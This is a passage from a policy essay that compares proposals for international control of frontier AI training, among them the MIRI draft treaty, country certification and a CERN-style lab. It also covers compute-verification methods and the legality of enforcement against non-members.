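- ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's strictest rules begin;
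- require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴;
- move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared and monitored site;
- restrict research that would make training more efficient or AI chips better.

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them, and they would bind every country. The draft would be an ordinary intergovernmental agreement for the two powers and a supranational authority for the rest. Either power could also block a surprise inspection on its own territory, because inspections of this kind would need the council's unanimous approval, though each would still use its own intelligence services to watch the other.

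This arrangement may be realistic, since neither the United States nor China is likely to let a majority of other countries decide what it can build. But a country that wanted a treaty in order to escape domination by those two powers would find them in charge of the treaty.

### Certification, shared laboratories and overlapping bodies

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a gentler system, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each government's laws and regulators met common standards for civilian AI. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from countries that failed certification, and could refuse to sell them chips.

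Aviation has a similar system. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's supervision of its airlines fell below international standards. Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the agency restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. The downgrade left Mexico free to regulate its airlines as it liked, but gave it a strong reason to improve.

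Certification might work well against a small country that tried to attract AI companies with weak rules. It would be much less effective against the United States or China, because cutting off trade with either would badly hurt the countries that did so. Once most companies used AI, customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods depended on uncertified systems. And because the plan covers only civilian AI, a government could pass every audit while its army trained a dangerous model.

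A joint laboratory would be meant to remove states' reason for racing one another. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that twelve countries founded in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council, and members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983. But CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A laboratory building the most capable AI could hardly publish everything, and every member's army would be interested in its work. The satellite organization Intelsat, which gave larger investors more votes, might be a model that suits the great powers better, although smaller members would have less reason to trust such a laboratory.

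Sharing the results of a joint AI laboratory would make coming second less damaging, which makes a pause easier to sustain in the model by Roussel and colleagues. But CERN never stopped the United States from building its own particle accelerators. If the laboratory's members promised to close their national AI projects, they would need the same inspections as under a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI" only briefly, as a variant of the plan for a single dominant project, and say that it has attracted less interest from policymakers.

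The remaining option has no central institution. Regional regulators, standards bodies, safety institutes and groups of chip-exporting countries would each handle part of the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a more deliberate version suggested by the researcher Haydn Belfield. It would combine national rules based on computing power, an inspection agency, an agreement on secure chips and a joint project led by the United States and its allies.

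A system of many separate bodies is hard for a tyrant to capture, and it can continue when one part fails. For example, Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on military and dual-use exports by consensus, and has obstructed updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Other members responded by adopting matching controls on some advanced technologies outside the group. But no one in such a system is responsible for noticing a dangerous project that falls outside every body's remit, and companies and governments can choose the body with the weakest rules.

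### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that inspectors checking any limit on training must confirm both that known data centres are doing what their owners declare and that nobody is hiding others. For a declared training run, they would need evidence of the data, code and computing that went into the model, genuine results from its safety tests, and proof that the chips did no undeclared work.

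Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence about whether states are complying with an AI agreement. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Governments could start using these three with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. Such a state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers have made much more progress.

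Work published in 2026 supports this assessment: Ansari rates twenty hardware methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now. Software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the owner cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own calculations would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If manufacturers had started in April 2026, such chips would be common between late 2031 and 2034.

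Cruder methods could come sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years. Researchers are also trying to fill the technical gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a cluster's data traffic in a way both sides could trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current drawn by an Nvidia chip to check whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared.

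None of this helps if inspectors don't know that a data centre exists. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as dangerous models need less computing, the search for hidden chips will fail before other kinds of control do. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large sites.

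Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run some 10,000 H100 chips. The MIRI draft requires governments to find clusters of more than 16 H100s. About 230 H100s running at half their rated speed could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in 100 days, using roughly a fortieth of that power. Governments would have to find such a cluster through sales records, informants or spies.

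Inspecting large data centres need not intrude much on ordinary life. The United States already keeps two resident government inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed on-site inspectors for their own companies in September 2026, according to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Governments would find it much harder to accept foreign inspectors in a military data centre, so the MIRI draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites. But those are the sites where a government would most likely hide a forbidden project.

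Limits on research would intrude more on people's lives. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods and includes the loss of privacy among their drawbacks.

### When a country refuses or leaves

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Both countries would therefore have to join an agreement at the same time, and nearly all others soon afterwards.

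Agreements that leave states sovereign can contain the danger only if both leading powers want them to. If either refused, other states could not force it to join without greater sacrifices than they would accept. The Netherlands and Taiwan could slow it down by withholding chipmaking machines and new chips, but it would still have the millions of chips already in its data centres.

The MIRI draft recognises a sovereign right to withdraw, but a country that used it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The ban on building superintelligence would still apply to that country after it left, and members could attack it if they had credible evidence that it was breaking the ban.

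A cheating government would not give a year's notice anyway. If it expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run a hundred times over the limit in about 23 days. Other states would have to notice, agree on a response and act within that time. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. This is too sweeping, since the Montreal Protocol has worked without one. But a country that broke that protocol could not gain a decisive military advantage in a month.

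Limiting trade with a country that never joined the agreement does not amount to supranational rule, because a sovereign state may decide whom it sells chips to, even if the refusal hurts. Force is different, and the draft would let members seize chips, sabotage projects or bomb data centres in countries outside the agreement, while asking other members not to retaliate. Under the law of treaties, an agreement creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, but the UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and training a model is not an armed attack. When Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

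If a treaty were imposed by force on states that had not joined it, those states would live under a rule they had never accepted, enforced by states with no legal authority over them. On this one subject, the non-members would be little freer than under a world government, and they would have no vote and no court to appeal to. Such a treaty could still be better than an uncontrolled race, but it would not leave all states sovereign.

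### Would inspection have to go deeper over time?

Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds a year, the same rate assumed in the earlier example of an agency's widening reach. The table shows how many H100s, running at half their rated speed, a hidden project would need to train a dangerous model in 100 days if this decline continued. It gives results for two guesses about how much computing such a model would need at the start.

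| Years after the agreement | If 10²⁴ calculations are enough at the start | If 10²⁶ are needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 234 chips | 23,400 chips |
| 2 | 26 | 2,600 |
| 4 | 3 | 289 |
| 6 | Less than 1 | 32 |
| 8 | Less than 1 | 4 |

On the more hopeful guess, within a year the project would become too small for satellites to find reliably. It would fit under the 16-chip limit in less than seven years on that guess, and in less than three on the other. Inspectors would then have to look for dangerous work in offices, universities and eventually homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Miotti also warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

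Governments could slow this down in two ways. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start, and old chips would gradually wear out. The few factories that make advanced chips would be much easier to watch than the buildings where the chips are used. Governments could also limit research into better algorithms, which is why the MIRI draft includes such limits.

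Restricting research would shift intrusive monitoring from computers to people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could perhaps keep track of the 5,000, but a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

AI systems can also help improve AI. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence by much, so their draft focuses on training. They warned that more capable models would also require controls on how people used them, which would be more invasive. By September 2026, Brakel and the UN human rights chief were calling for immediate limits on companies' use of AI to improve AI.

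An agreement between sovereign states could probably hold back large training projects for several years if Washington and Beijing both supported it. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which they say could take decades. If the limits on research failed, a dangerous project could fit under the 16-chip limit in less than seven years, even by the more optimistic estimates in the table.
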